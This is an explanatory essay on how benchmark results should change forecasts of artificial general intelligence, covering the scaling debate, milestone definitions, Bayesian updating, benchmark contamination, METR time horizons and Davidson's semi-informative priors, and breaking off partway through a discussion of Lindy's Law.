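# How new benchmark results should change forecasts of artificial general intelligence

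## What is being forecast, and why general reasoning matters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work. There is no agreed test for it, and researchers, companies and forecasting websites define it somewhat differently. Many of them still publish estimates of when it will arrive. A forecaster's "timeline" is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated milestone.

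Most of these estimates now depend on expectations about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn to predict what comes next in a large body of text, and developers then train them further to follow instructions and work through problems. Researchers disagree about whether such systems can become AGI, and much of the disagreement is about whether they can reason about problems unlike those in their training data. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, provide evidence on this. A new benchmark result may therefore give a forecaster reason to change a predicted date, but the size of the change depends on what the benchmark measures and what the forecaster already believed.

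### The dispute of mid-2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a 165-page series of essays published that June, is the best-known case for early dates. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and then founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, called the series a useful synthesis of high-level Silicon Valley conversations but warned that it rested on "lots of speculation and projection".

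He extended past trends. By his estimate, OpenAI's models went from the abilities of a preschooler to those of a smart high-schooler in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Computing power was growing a little over threefold a year, and better algorithms had about the same effect again. Together they gave a gain of about tenfold a year, or ten-thousandfold over four years. He added gains from "unhobbling", which means removing obvious handicaps, for instance by turning a chatbot into an agent that can use tools. He concluded that another jump of the same size was likely by 2027, enough to produce AI that could do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. Vast numbers of copies could then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

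Scaling means improving models with more computing power, data and training rather than with a new kind of system. Its arithmetic is easy to follow, but the step from a ten-thousandfold increase to a given rise in ability is much less certain, because it relies on one earlier jump and a comparison with schoolchildren. Aschenbrenner also did not assign the outcome a probability. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that he presented it as one plausible course, which severe data limits or slower algorithmic progress could disrupt.

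François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, held nearly the opposite view and explained his reasons in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop* (2024). He was launching a million-dollar prize for ARC, a benchmark of small grid puzzles that he had designed to resist memorization. On Chollet's account, a language model is a kind of memory. Training fills it with small solution programs, and when given a problem, the model retrieves a program that fits and runs it with the new values. This works for school arithmetic because a finite set of patterns covers it. But he argued that the model cannot assemble a new program on the spot for a problem whose pattern was not in its training. His example was the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common online, but failed at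 nine, although the procedure is the same.

Chollet distinguished skill from intelligence. More training gives a model more skills and makes it more useful, but he uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to pick up an unfamiliar skill quickly from very little data. If he is right, rising scores on most benchmarks cannot show that scaling leads to AGI, because those benchmarks reward memory.

Patel gave Chollet a counterexample. Google had given its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book and a dictionary for a language with fewer than 200 living speakers, and the model could then translate into it. Chollet replied that the model had probably found a suitable template in its training data. Patel objected that Chollet would relabel any success with novelty as interpolation. The objection has some force, because no result can count against Chollet's theory if every success counts as retrieval. But Chollet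 did name results that would shift his view. He wanted to see a "critical mass of cases" in which a model adapts to tasks that are truly new to it. He also said that a score of about 80% on ARC would "quite possibly" mean that language models were on track for AGI, provided that nobody had trained the model to anticipate the test.

Many others shared his doubts. *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which surveyed 475 experts. Of those who responded, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. It is unclear from the wording what they would have said about scaled-up models with better tools around them.

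### What general reasoning means

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024), by the pseudonymous AI safety writer eggsyntax, turned this quarrel into a question for forecasters. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of a larger question. The essay defines general reasoning as the ability to think carefully and precisely, step by step, combined with the ability to do so in novel situations, though eggsyntax grants that this definition is incomplete and controversial. A pocket calculator doesn't meet it because it is precise only within a fixed set of operations, and neither does a chatbot that improvises loosely on an unfamiliar topic. Other writers use "planning" mainly for the careful steps, while Chollet's "intelligence" refers mainly to the novelty, so people who seem to contradict each other are sometimes discussing different parts of the definition.

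The question is about models as people use them, generating text one token at a time, rather than what the network can compute in a single pass. Theory does not rule out general reasoning under those conditions. eggsyntax cites work showing that the transformer, the architecture these models use, can in principle support it. Only experiments can settle whether training on text prediction produces the ability.

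General reasoning is also a matter of degree. As late as 2020, some researchers argued that no pure language model would ever correctly complete the phrase "Three plus five equals". Models trained mostly on English text then surprised nearly everyone by translating between languages. In mid-2024, the leading models could write decent code and solve many scientific problems, yet they did badly at planning puzzles that most people find straightforward. That record could be interpreted as general reasoning with gaps, or as generalization only slightly beyond a very large number of examples.

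People also have gaps in their abilities. eggsyntax gives the example of seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe, which is easy to define but which hardly anyone could play mentally without long training or some external aid. Nobody takes this as proof that humans cannot reason. People feel that any intelligent system ought to solve problems close to ordinary human experience, and that problems far from it should not count. Chollet similarly conceded to Patel that human thought is always some mixture of pattern matching and reasoning, even when someone is proving a theorem.

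This makes both failures and successes hard to interpret. A single striking failure reveals a limit, but it doesn't show that the successes involve no general reasoning. A single striking success may be partly due to a similar problem in the training data, and eggsyntax observes that there is still no good account of what counts as inside or outside the range of that data.

### Why the answer bears on dates

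How failures of general reasoning should affect an AGI forecast depends on whether they reflect a real limit of language models and, if so, whether scaling or scaffolding can remove it. Scaffolding is software around a model, such as code execution, memory or repeated attempts, that helps it do a task. If neither removes the limit, at least one significant breakthrough still separates language models from AGI, and eggsyntax concludes that forecasters should distrust arguments that extend straight lines on graphs. Trends in computing power can't predict when that breakthrough will happen, so it would be sensible to move the forecast later and spread it over a wider range of years.

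Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, in another conversation with Patel that eggsyntax reports, attributed the failures to unreliability rather than to something missing. Suppose a task takes 15 steps and a model gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors. It completes the task with probability 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, that rises to about 86%. On this view, the model can already do every part of the task, and further scaling should be enough to fix the failures.

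In 2024 it was harder to judge whether scaffolding would work. With scaffolding, a model can pass planning to a conventional planning program, or write code and run it. Early work on ARC with a code interpreter looked promising, but AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two much-discussed attempts to build agents from language models, had disappointed. Calls to outside tools were also slow, which would matter if a model needed one each time it reasoned carefully.

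General reasoning matters particularly to forecasts in which AI speeds up AI research. In *General Reasoning in LLMs*, an overview of a later series of posts, eggsyntax argues that models can do this research only if they can reason in unfamiliar domains. By then, eggsyntax had come to see no fundamental architectural obstacle to such reasoning. But if AI speeds up AI research, the need for a breakthrough is also weaker evidence that AGI is far off. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo names learning on the job and learning from little data as especially plausible weaknesses of current systems. He doubts that AI needs to overcome either one before it can greatly accelerate AI research, and he expects the missing breakthroughs to start arriving soon after it does.

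Sceptics can reply with a stronger version of their position, described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and people checked. On this view, current systems may lack both what AGI requires and the ability to invent the architectures that would supply it. People would then have to find the breakthrough themselves, at human speed. How far a lack of general reasoning should push back a forecast of AGI therefore depends a good deal on whether models without it could still help researchers find it.

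How much general reasoning matters also depends on the milestone. Chollet told Patel that memorization could automate almost anything as long as the work does not change. AI might therefore replace a large share of office workers without general reasoning as he understands it, but it probably could not take over research that way.

### The milestones behind the dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has largely replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes two of them in plain words. Other forecasts use their own definitions. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 published researchers for the organisation AI Impacts and asked about "high-level machine intelligence", among many other things, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The Forecasting Research Institute put its own definition to a standing panel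 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has separate questions on "weak" and "strong" AGI.

| Milestone | Who uses it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | AI Futures Project | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI Futures Project | AI can carry out all AI research and development, which makes human researchers obsolete |
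| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | AI Futures Project | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| High-level machine intelligence | Grace and colleagues | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |
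| "Weak" AGI | Metaculus | AI meets a published set of checkable capability thresholds |
| "Strong" AGI | Metaculus | AI meets a harder set, which includes robotics |

An Automated Coder could exist years before an AI that matches top experts at law or medicine. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts full automation of AI research, which also has little direct bearing on other professions. Definitions differ on physical work too, since "every task" includes plumbing and surgery but "cognitive tasks" does not. Metaculus needs criteria that the site can eventually rule on. Sarma and colleagues think this requirement narrows the target and probably makes the forecast dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

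The same term can refer to different thresholds. Some years earlier, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) had also asked experts about "high-level machine intelligence", but they meant a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That is a much lower threshold than the AI Impacts survey's definition, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The two definitions are easy to confuse, and in one passage Sarma and colleagues attach Müller and Bostrom's wording to the AI Impacts results.

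The wording of a question can change forecasts even when the underlying event looks the same. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, respondents gave dates roughly seventy years later, and the researchers could not explain why. They had told respondents in both cases to consider feasibility and not adoption, but they suspect that some people considered adoption anyway. The first capable system could appear in a laboratory decades before it affects the economy, so forecasts of the two events can differ by decades and both be right.

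### Probabilities, medians and scores

The probability of AGI by some year is how strongly a forecaster believes it will arrive by then, from 0% (impossible) to 100% (certain). It cannot be a frequency from repeated trials, because AGI will arrive once or not at all. A conditional probability, written P(A | B), is the probability of A assuming B is true. For example, a forecaster might give one probability of AGI within ten years if language models can reason in general, and a much lower one if they cannot.

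Odds express a probability as a ratio, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. An 80% chance is odds of 4:1, and a 50% chance is even odds, or 1:1. Odds show some changes that are easy to miss in percentages. For example, moving from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds, from 49:1 to 99:1.

The median of a timeline is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the milestone will have been reached. If someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2038 and 90% by 2080, their median is 2038. They are not predicting that AGI will arrive in 2038, which may not be the most likely single year. Someone who thinks AGI will probably never arrive has no median date. Forecasts with the same median can also differ in spread. In December 2025, Kokotajlo kept his model's median but widened the range on both sides.

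Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of years and probabilities from each survey respondent, fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's pairs, and averaged the curves. Their headline "50% year" is when the averaged curve crosses 50%. It summarizes a group whose members may disagree widely, so few of them may give that year themselves.

Benchmark scores, too, are harder to interpret than they look. Testers run a model through a harness, the software and rules that determine things like which tools the model may use and how many attempts it gets. The same model can score very differently under different harnesses. Test questions can also leak into training data. Sarma and colleagues add that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them.

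Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen. If a calibrated forecaster assigns 70% to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them should happen. But someone who always quotes the long-run average can be perfectly calibrated and know nothing about individual cases. Forecasters therefore also use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and lower is better. Both measures need questions whose answers are known, and no forecaster has a track record on the arrival of AGI. Metaculus has a strong record on short-term questions, but Sarma and colleagues caution that this does not guarantee accuracy about an event without precedent.

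## How a test result should change a probability

Nobody can yet check forecasts of AGI against the outcome, but probability theory still constrains them. Forecasters can start with different probabilities. Once a forecaster has said how likely a test result is under each hypothesis, the theory determines how much that result should change their probability.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose the hypothesis is that language models can reason in general, and the result is a high score on a new benchmark. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the high score if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule then has a short form:

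new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

With H for the hypothesis and E for the result, the same rule in symbols is:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

Here is an example with invented numbers. A forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that language models can reason in general. If they can, the forecaster expects a high score with 60% probability, since the benchmark is hard and a capable model might also fail for a reason unrelated to reasoning, such as a confusing answer format. If they can't, the forecaster puts the probability of a high score at 20%, because the model may have seen enough similar problems to score well anyway. The likelihood ratio is 60%/20%, or 3. A high score therefore raises the forecaster's odds from 1:1 to 3:1, which is a probability of 75%.

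The model may also fail to score highly. That result has a probability of 0.4 if models can reason in general and 0.8 if they cannot, so the likelihood ratio is one half. The odds become 1:2, and the forecaster's probability that models can reason in general drops to 33%.

This calculation does not use the score itself. A jump from 5% to 60% on a benchmark is no evidence of general reasoning if models without that ability would make the same jump as often as models with it. The size of the update also depends a good deal on the forecaster's starting probability. A likelihood ratio of 3 raises a probability of 10% to 25%, but raises a probability of 90% only to 96%.

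Success and failure on the same test can also change a forecast by very different amounts. A very hard benchmark is informative mainly when a model does well on it. Suppose a high score had a probability of 0.06 if models can reason in general and 0.02 if they cannot. The ratio is still 3, so success would take the forecaster to 75%. Failure would lower their forecast only to 49%, because they expected failure either way.

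### Conservation of expected evidence

Before the test in the original example, the forecaster's probability of a high score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.4. So there is a 40% chance of ending at 75% and a 60% chance of ending at 33%. The average of the two, weighted by those chances, is 30% + 20% = 50%, which is the forecaster's starting probability.

This holds for any numbers. It is usually called conservation of expected evidence, and *Somewhat against “just update all the way”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states it as the principle that a person's current belief should equal the expected value of their future belief. A forecaster who would raise a probability after a success must therefore lower it after a failure. For example, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt lowered his probability of very early AGI after unusually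 fast progress failed to appear.

A result that was certain under both hypotheses has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the forecaster's probability. If a high score had a probability of 0.99 if models can reason in general and 0.9 if they cannot, seeing one moves the forecaster from 50% to about 52%. A low score would have moved them to about 9%. Much of the news about AI reports expected results. Scores rise with each new model, as nearly everyone predicted, so the rise alone justifies only a small change.

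The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described a mistake people make in updating how worried they are about the risks of AI. When a company releases a model such as GPT-4 and people find it better than the previous one, many who had not been worried become much more worried. That makes sense if the improvement surprised them. But if they could have foreseen that the next model would impress them, they should have become more worried before it came out.

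The principle also limits how likely a forecaster can consider a large change in their estimate. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by a certain year at 10% cannot consistently believe there is a 30% chance that their estimate will be 50% or higher next spring. Those cases alone would contribute at least 0.3 × 50%, or 15%, to the average of their possible future estimates, and the remaining cases could not bring that average down to 10%. They can give such a rise at most a 20% chance.

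Steady movement in one direction does not always break the rule. A commenter on *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* points out that almost any observation can push a forecaster slightly the same way, as long as rare observations would push them much further the other way. For example, a person who thinks a bridge is sound becomes a little more confident with each lorry that crosses it, and would change their mind completely if it collapsed. The LessWrong post on updating "all the way" likewise defends people whose probabilities slowly rise over a long period. An outsider cannot tell from a steady rise alone whether the forecaster was ignoring a trend or allowing for a sharp reversal that never came.

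Forecasts sometimes drift for a bad reason. If readers punish visible changes of mind, a forecaster at 75% has a reason to move only to 70% this week, even though the evidence already supports 50%, and to make the rest of the change over the next few months. Anyone who knows this can predict the later changes, which should not be possible if the forecaster is consistent.

### Several benchmarks, one cause

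New models are usually released with high scores on many benchmarks at once. A forecaster can multiply the likelihood ratios only if the scores are independent of each other, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. In that case, three high scores with a ratio of 3 each would give odds of 27:1, and the forecaster in the example would go from 50% to 96%.

That multiplication is correct only if the scores are independent once one knows whether models can reason in general. Often they are not. Perhaps the developer trained the model on far more competition mathematics, and all three benchmarks contain a lot of it. After seeing the first high score, the forecaster should then expect the others, whichever hypothesis is true. The right ratio for the second score takes the first as known:

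P(second | first, H) / P(second | first, not H)

Suppose these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8. The ratio is 1.125, so the odds go from 3:1 to 3.375:1. The second score raises the forecaster's probability from 75% to 77%, and the third will probably raise it by even less. If the three benchmarks had tested quite different things, with different question writers and no common training data behind the gains, the final probability should be closer to 96%.

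In practice, people disagree about how independent the evidence is. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's data have only 14 samples between one and four hours, the range that mattered in 2025, and that the topics of these samples are public. A company could train its models on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to. One commenter replied that the case for exponential growth also rests on the trend of the preceding six years and on similar trends in other datasets.

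The six-year trend is the stronger part of this reply, because nobody could have produced the earlier data points by aiming at the 2025 tasks. The other datasets support the reply to the extent that they could have shown something different. If companies train heavily on software tasks that a program can check, and the other datasets also consist largely of such tasks, the same training may have raised scores on all of them.

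### Contaminated and selected scores

A high benchmark score may have an explanation other than general reasoning. The test questions may have leaked into the training data, which researchers call contamination. The developer may have trained the model on problems much like those in the test, or tried many tests and settings and published the best results. Each of these makes a high score more likely even if models cannot reason in general.

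Suppose such suspicions lead the forecaster in the example to raise that probability from 0.2 to 0.4 and change nothing else. The likelihood ratio for a high score falls from 3 to 1.5, so a high score now raises the forecast from 50% to 60% instead of 75%. Without a high score, the ratio is 0.4/0.6 and the forecast falls to 40%. The overall chance of a high score is now one half, so the average forecast after the test is again 50%.

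A forecaster can adjust for contamination on suspicion alone. A figure like 0.4 could come from a one-in-four chance of a leak so bad that any model would score highly. Without general reasoning, the probability of a high score is then 0.2 plus a quarter of the remaining 0.8, which makes 0.4. But a leak would also help a model that can reason, so the 0.6 should rise to 0.7. The ratio falls to 1.75, and a high score takes the forecaster to 64%. The suspected leak doesn't weaken the evidence from a low score, which still takes the forecaster to 33%, because a low score rules out such a leak.

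Selective reporting can weaken the evidence more. On the clean benchmark, the probability of a high score is 0.6 if models can reason in general and 0.2 if they cannot. If a developer makes three independent attempts and announces only the best, the chances of at least one high score are 94% (1 − 0.4³) and 49% (1 − 0.8³). A forecaster who started at 50% should then move to 66%. With ten attempts, the chances are nearly 100% and 89%, and the forecaster should move only to 53%. Real attempts overlap and are rarely independent, which reduces the effect, but a reader who doesn't know how many there were cannot work out the ratio between the two chances. This makes tests with private questions valuable, because an outside body runs the model under rules that it fixed in advance.

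### Why one result can move people in opposite directions

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in spring 2025, found that the length of tasks AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months for six years, and perhaps faster since 2024. If the trend continued and carried over to real work, AI systems would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years.

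The LessWrong post *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* defined AGI as AI that can replace most workers, or at least most remote workers. It concluded that the study provided little information about AGI beyond "evidence against the most aggressive forecasts", though many readers took the study as confirmation that AGI was close. The tasks were tidy pieces of software work, and a tool that completes half of them would still need human engineers.

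A commenter objected, citing conservation of expected evidence. If readers would have moved their AGI forecasts later had the paper found that month-long software tasks were 20 years away, they must move them earlier now that it has found five years, or possibly two and a half on the recent faster trend. The commenter made an exception for readers who had expected even faster progress.

The post addresses such readers. It starts from a horizon of an hour and a half and calculates that doubling every three and a half months would take about two years to reach tasks that last a month. Allowing another two years to get from there to AGI gives 2029, so even these fast assumptions do not lead to AGI by 2027.

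Another comment in the thread said that the right response depended on a person's starting probability of AGI by 2027. Someone who had been at 50%, as Daniel Kokotajlo had, should go down a bit. People at 20 to 25%, like the commenter, should stay about where they were, and those at 10% or less should probably go up. The commenter is likely Eli Lifland, since the comment mentions "my timelines model" and *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) had modeled when AI would match the best human programmers.

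If forecasters consider only two hypotheses and agree on the likelihoods, they cannot move in opposite directions, because a likelihood ratio above 1 raises everyone's probability and a ratio below 1 lowers it. But "no AGI by 2027" covers very different futures. Suppose everyone agrees that METR's trend had a probability of 0.4 if AGI arrives by 2027, 0.5 if it arrives between 2028 and 2040, and 0.2 if it arrives later or never. These numbers are invented, as are the four forecasters below.

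| Forecaster | By 2027, before | 2028 to 2040, before | Later or never, before | By 2027, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 45% | 5% | 46% |
| B | 25% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 70% | 14% |
| D | 10% | 85% | 5% | 8% |

Forecaster A puts nearly all the remaining probability on the 2030s, which fit METR's trend better than 2027 does, so A's probability for 2027 falls. C puts most of the remainder on a distant date or none, which fits the trend worse than 2027 does, so C's probability for 2027 rises. For B, the effects of the two alternatives cancel out, and the probability for 2027 stays at 25%. The result still changes B's forecast, because it halves the probability of a distant date.

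The comment's rule of thumb needs a qualification, because D starts at 10%, the same as C, but moves in the opposite direction. Whether someone at 10% should raise their probability depends on where they have put the other 90%. The comment was presumably meant for people who doubted that AGI would come soon at all, and the advice is right for them.

A commenter in the thread recalled moving their forecast towards earlier dates after seeing a preliminary version of the results, which showed only the recent, faster trend. The full version added the slower six-year trend, and the commenter moved most of the way back. Reversing like this is reasonable because Bayes' rule gives the same answer in whatever order the evidence arrives, so the two changes together should equal the single change that the full paper would have caused.

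Later results can reverse the direction of an update. METR (2026) reported in January that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper. This is a doubling every three and a half months, about the pace the post used as its fast case. For someone who had expected a doubling every seven months, it is evidence for earlier dates. But METR also warned that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. Imprecision moves likelihood ratios towards 1, because a noisy measurement could have come out the same way under either rate of growth.

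### Years that pass without AGI

A forecast should also change with each year that passes without AGI, because each such year is a kind of failed test. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, works out how much these failures should count. It deliberately ignores nearly everything about AI except how long and how hard people have tried to build AGI. It defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost.

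Davidson begins with a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Davidson treats each year since 1956, when the field of AI began, as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and initially assumes that every value of that chance is equally likely. After n years without AGI, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/(n + 2). With 64 such years by 2020, that is 1/66, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20%.

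Applied at the outset in 1956, the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. A sensible forecast would have started much lower, because hardly any ambitious research project succeeds in its first year. The rule also gives different answers if a trial lasts a month or two years instead of one year, and that choice shouldn't matter.

Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial, and how firmly to hold that belief. The second choice takes the form of "virtual successes", imaginary successes observed before the real trials began. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the expected chance of success on the next trial is:

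E(p) = 1 / (N + n/v)

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example of how the number of virtual successes, v, affects an update. With one virtual success, a starting probability of 1/100 falls to 1/200 after 100 failures. With ten, which represent a more firmly held opinion, it falls only to 1/110.

For AGI, Davidson's central choice is a first-trial probability of 1/300 with one virtual success. The 1/300 figure comes from comparisons with other ambitious technologies and discoveries, including 11 scientific and technical achievements that took a median of 75 years. Davidson calls all of these arguments fairly weak and would accept a first-trial probability anywhere from 1/1000 to 1/100.

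After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. The probability of getting through the 16 years to 2036 without AGI is:

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

The chance that AGI does not arrive by 2036 is about 96%, which leaves a 4% chance that it does. Sixty-four years of failure have reduced the yearly chance by less than a fifth, from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. In this framework, anyone who puts the chance below about 5% does so mainly because they believed, before counting those failures, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

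After another six years without AGI, the same arithmetic lowers the yearly chance only to 1/370. The probability of AGI by 2036 falls further, from 4.2% to 2.6%, because ten years are left instead of sixteen. A forecast for a fixed date can therefore drop by more than a third even if the forecaster has learned little about how hard AGI is.

With one virtual success, the median wait after n failures is N + n − 1 years. Each year without AGI adds a year to that wait, and the wait now starts a year later, so the median date moves two years later. A forecaster can therefore follow the rule perfectly and still see the date recede, which people often mock in AGI forecasts. These delays are balanced by the small chance each year that AGI arrives, which would bring the date forward to that year.

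Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in total research effort, or in the computing power behind the largest AI system, as a trial, instead of each calendar year. Because both were growing quickly, many more trials would occur before 2036, and the central estimates rose to 8% for research effort and 15% for computing power. Combining the approaches, with some weight on AGI being impossible, gave 8% overall. Other choices that Davidson found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

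This method does not consider what AI systems can do. Davidson lists the omission as a weakness and notes that it made the near-term probabilities too high, since the systems of 2021 were far from AGI. A forecaster should therefore use the estimate as a starting point and update it with other evidence. If a benchmark result is three times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it does not, the result raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 21%. This ratio of 3 concerns when AGI arrives, whereas the ratio in the earlier example concerned whether models have general reasoning. To turn a probability of general reasoning into a probability of AGI by a given date, a forecaster also needs to estimate how likely AGI is by that date if models have the ability and if they lack it.

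### Where the likelihoods come from

Nobody knows these likelihoods, which is a serious objection to this method. We have no set of past AI technologies, some capable of general reasoning and some not, from which to count how often each kind scored well on a new test. The likelihoods are therefore judgments, and two careful people's estimates can differ several-fold.

*Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, another LessWrong post, argues that the hard part is understanding the hypotheses. To estimate how likely a result would be under each hypothesis, a forecaster has to imagine that the hypothesis is true, even if they think it quite unlikely. Someone convinced that language models only retrieve patterns may never have considered what a general reasoner would score when it performs poorly. Patel's complaint that Chollet could relabel any success as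 interpolation implies that Chollet's likelihood ratio is always 1. By naming an ARC score that might change his mind, Chollet committed to a ratio above 1 for at least one result.

Likelihoods can also change with further thought, without new data. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* argued that progress on METR's tasks seemed to depend on using ever more computing power each time a model runs, so large numbers of superhuman programmers might not appear suddenly. Its author withdrew the point after a reader observed that developers could train models that use less computing power on the reasoning of models that use more.

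The numbers are still useful if people write them down before the result comes in. Suppose a forecaster is at 50% and thinks there is a 40% chance of a high score. They say they would go up to 75% after a high score and stay at 50% otherwise, since one failure proves little. Their expected future belief is 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 50%, which is 60%. It should equal their current 50%, so at least one of the numbers has to change. If they waited until after the test, they would give only the update for the result that happened, and nobody would notice the contradiction. It would also be much easier by then to decide that a success was impressive or that it was always going to happen.

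Vague predictions allow the same evasion. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all. But it has to define "powerful AI" more precisely before the prediction can be proved wrong, and it gives this precise version about a 6% chance of coming true by early 2027. It also says that intermediate predictions from Anthropic would have been useful, because readers could have updated along the way.

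Rough likelihoods are often enough to determine the direction and approximate size of a change in probability. If the ratio for a high score lies somewhere between 1.5 and 6, a forecaster at 50% should end up between 60% and 86%. That range is wide, but it rules out both leaving the forecast unchanged and treating the question as settled. Updating consistently does not guarantee accuracy, though. Someone who gives a high score a probability of 0.5 if models cannot reason in general will go only from 50% to 55%, and they are as consistent as the forecaster who said 0.2 and went to 75%. Judging which of them is more accurate would require checking how often results like this one turned out as each expected.

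## Forecasts that rest on a condition

A forecaster who becomes more confident in language models still has to work out what that means for the date of AGI. AGI might also arrive if language models fall short, through some other kind of system. The forecast therefore has two branches:

P(AGI by a date) = P(AGI by then | models scale) × P(models scale) + P(AGI by then | they do not) × P(they do not)

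Here "models scale" means that scaling and scaffolding are enough to take language models to AGI. This condition doesn't set a date for AGI, which might not arrive until 2060 even if the condition is true.

In an invented example, a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance if models scale and a 15% chance if they don't, and is 65% confident that they do. The first case contributes 0.60 × 0.65, or 39%, and the second contributes 0.15 × 0.35, or about 5%, for a total of about 44%. A benchmark result then raises the forecaster's confidence that models scale to 80%, which requires a likelihood ratio of a little over 2. The total rises to 48% + 3%, or 51%.

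A second forecaster agrees with all of this except the 15%, and puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 40% even if language models fail. The same benchmark result raises the second forecast only from 53% to 56%.

The total changes by the gap between the branches multiplied by the change in the probability that models scale. For the first forecaster that is 45 points × 0.15, or about 7 points, and for the second, 20 points × 0.15, or 3 points. If the gap were zero, evidence about whether models scale could not change the total.

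So eggsyntax's claim that general reasoning is a crux for timelines depends on whether language models need that ability to reach AGI, and on how much later AGI would come if they never got it. Benchmark results for language models provide very little evidence about the length of that delay.

The gap also depends on the forecast year. The first forecaster might give AGI by 2028 a 10% chance if models scale and 2% if they don't, and AGI by 2100 a 95% chance if models scale and 85% if they don't. Raising their confidence that models scale from 65% to 80% would then add between one and two percentage points to either forecast. The condition matters most for years by which AGI would probably have arrived if models scale but probably not if they don't.

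This calculation keeps the probability of AGI in each branch fixed, but a benchmark result can change those probabilities too. If the high score came a year earlier than expected, the forecaster might also raise the chance of AGI by 2035 in the first branch from 60% to 70%, which would bring the total to 59% instead of 51%. Anyone who reports a large change after a benchmark result should be able to say which of the three probabilities they changed.

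### How soon a new paradigm might come

People who think that language models cannot become AGI often conclude that AGI is far off. Scott Alexander disputes this inference in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He assumes for the sake of argument that AGI needs a "new paradigm", then asks how large an advance that must be and how long such advances take.

He treats the history of AI as a family tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, multi-layer networks from 1967, modern deep learning from about 2010, and the transformer from 2017. He argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the human brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. The sceptics Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus think the field went wrong with the transformer and the language models built on it. If they are right, the field may need another advance about as large as the transformer, or at worst one as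 large as deep learning.

To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If t years have passed since the last advance of a given size, the usual mathematical form of the rule is:

P(the wait lasts more than s further years) = t / (t + s)

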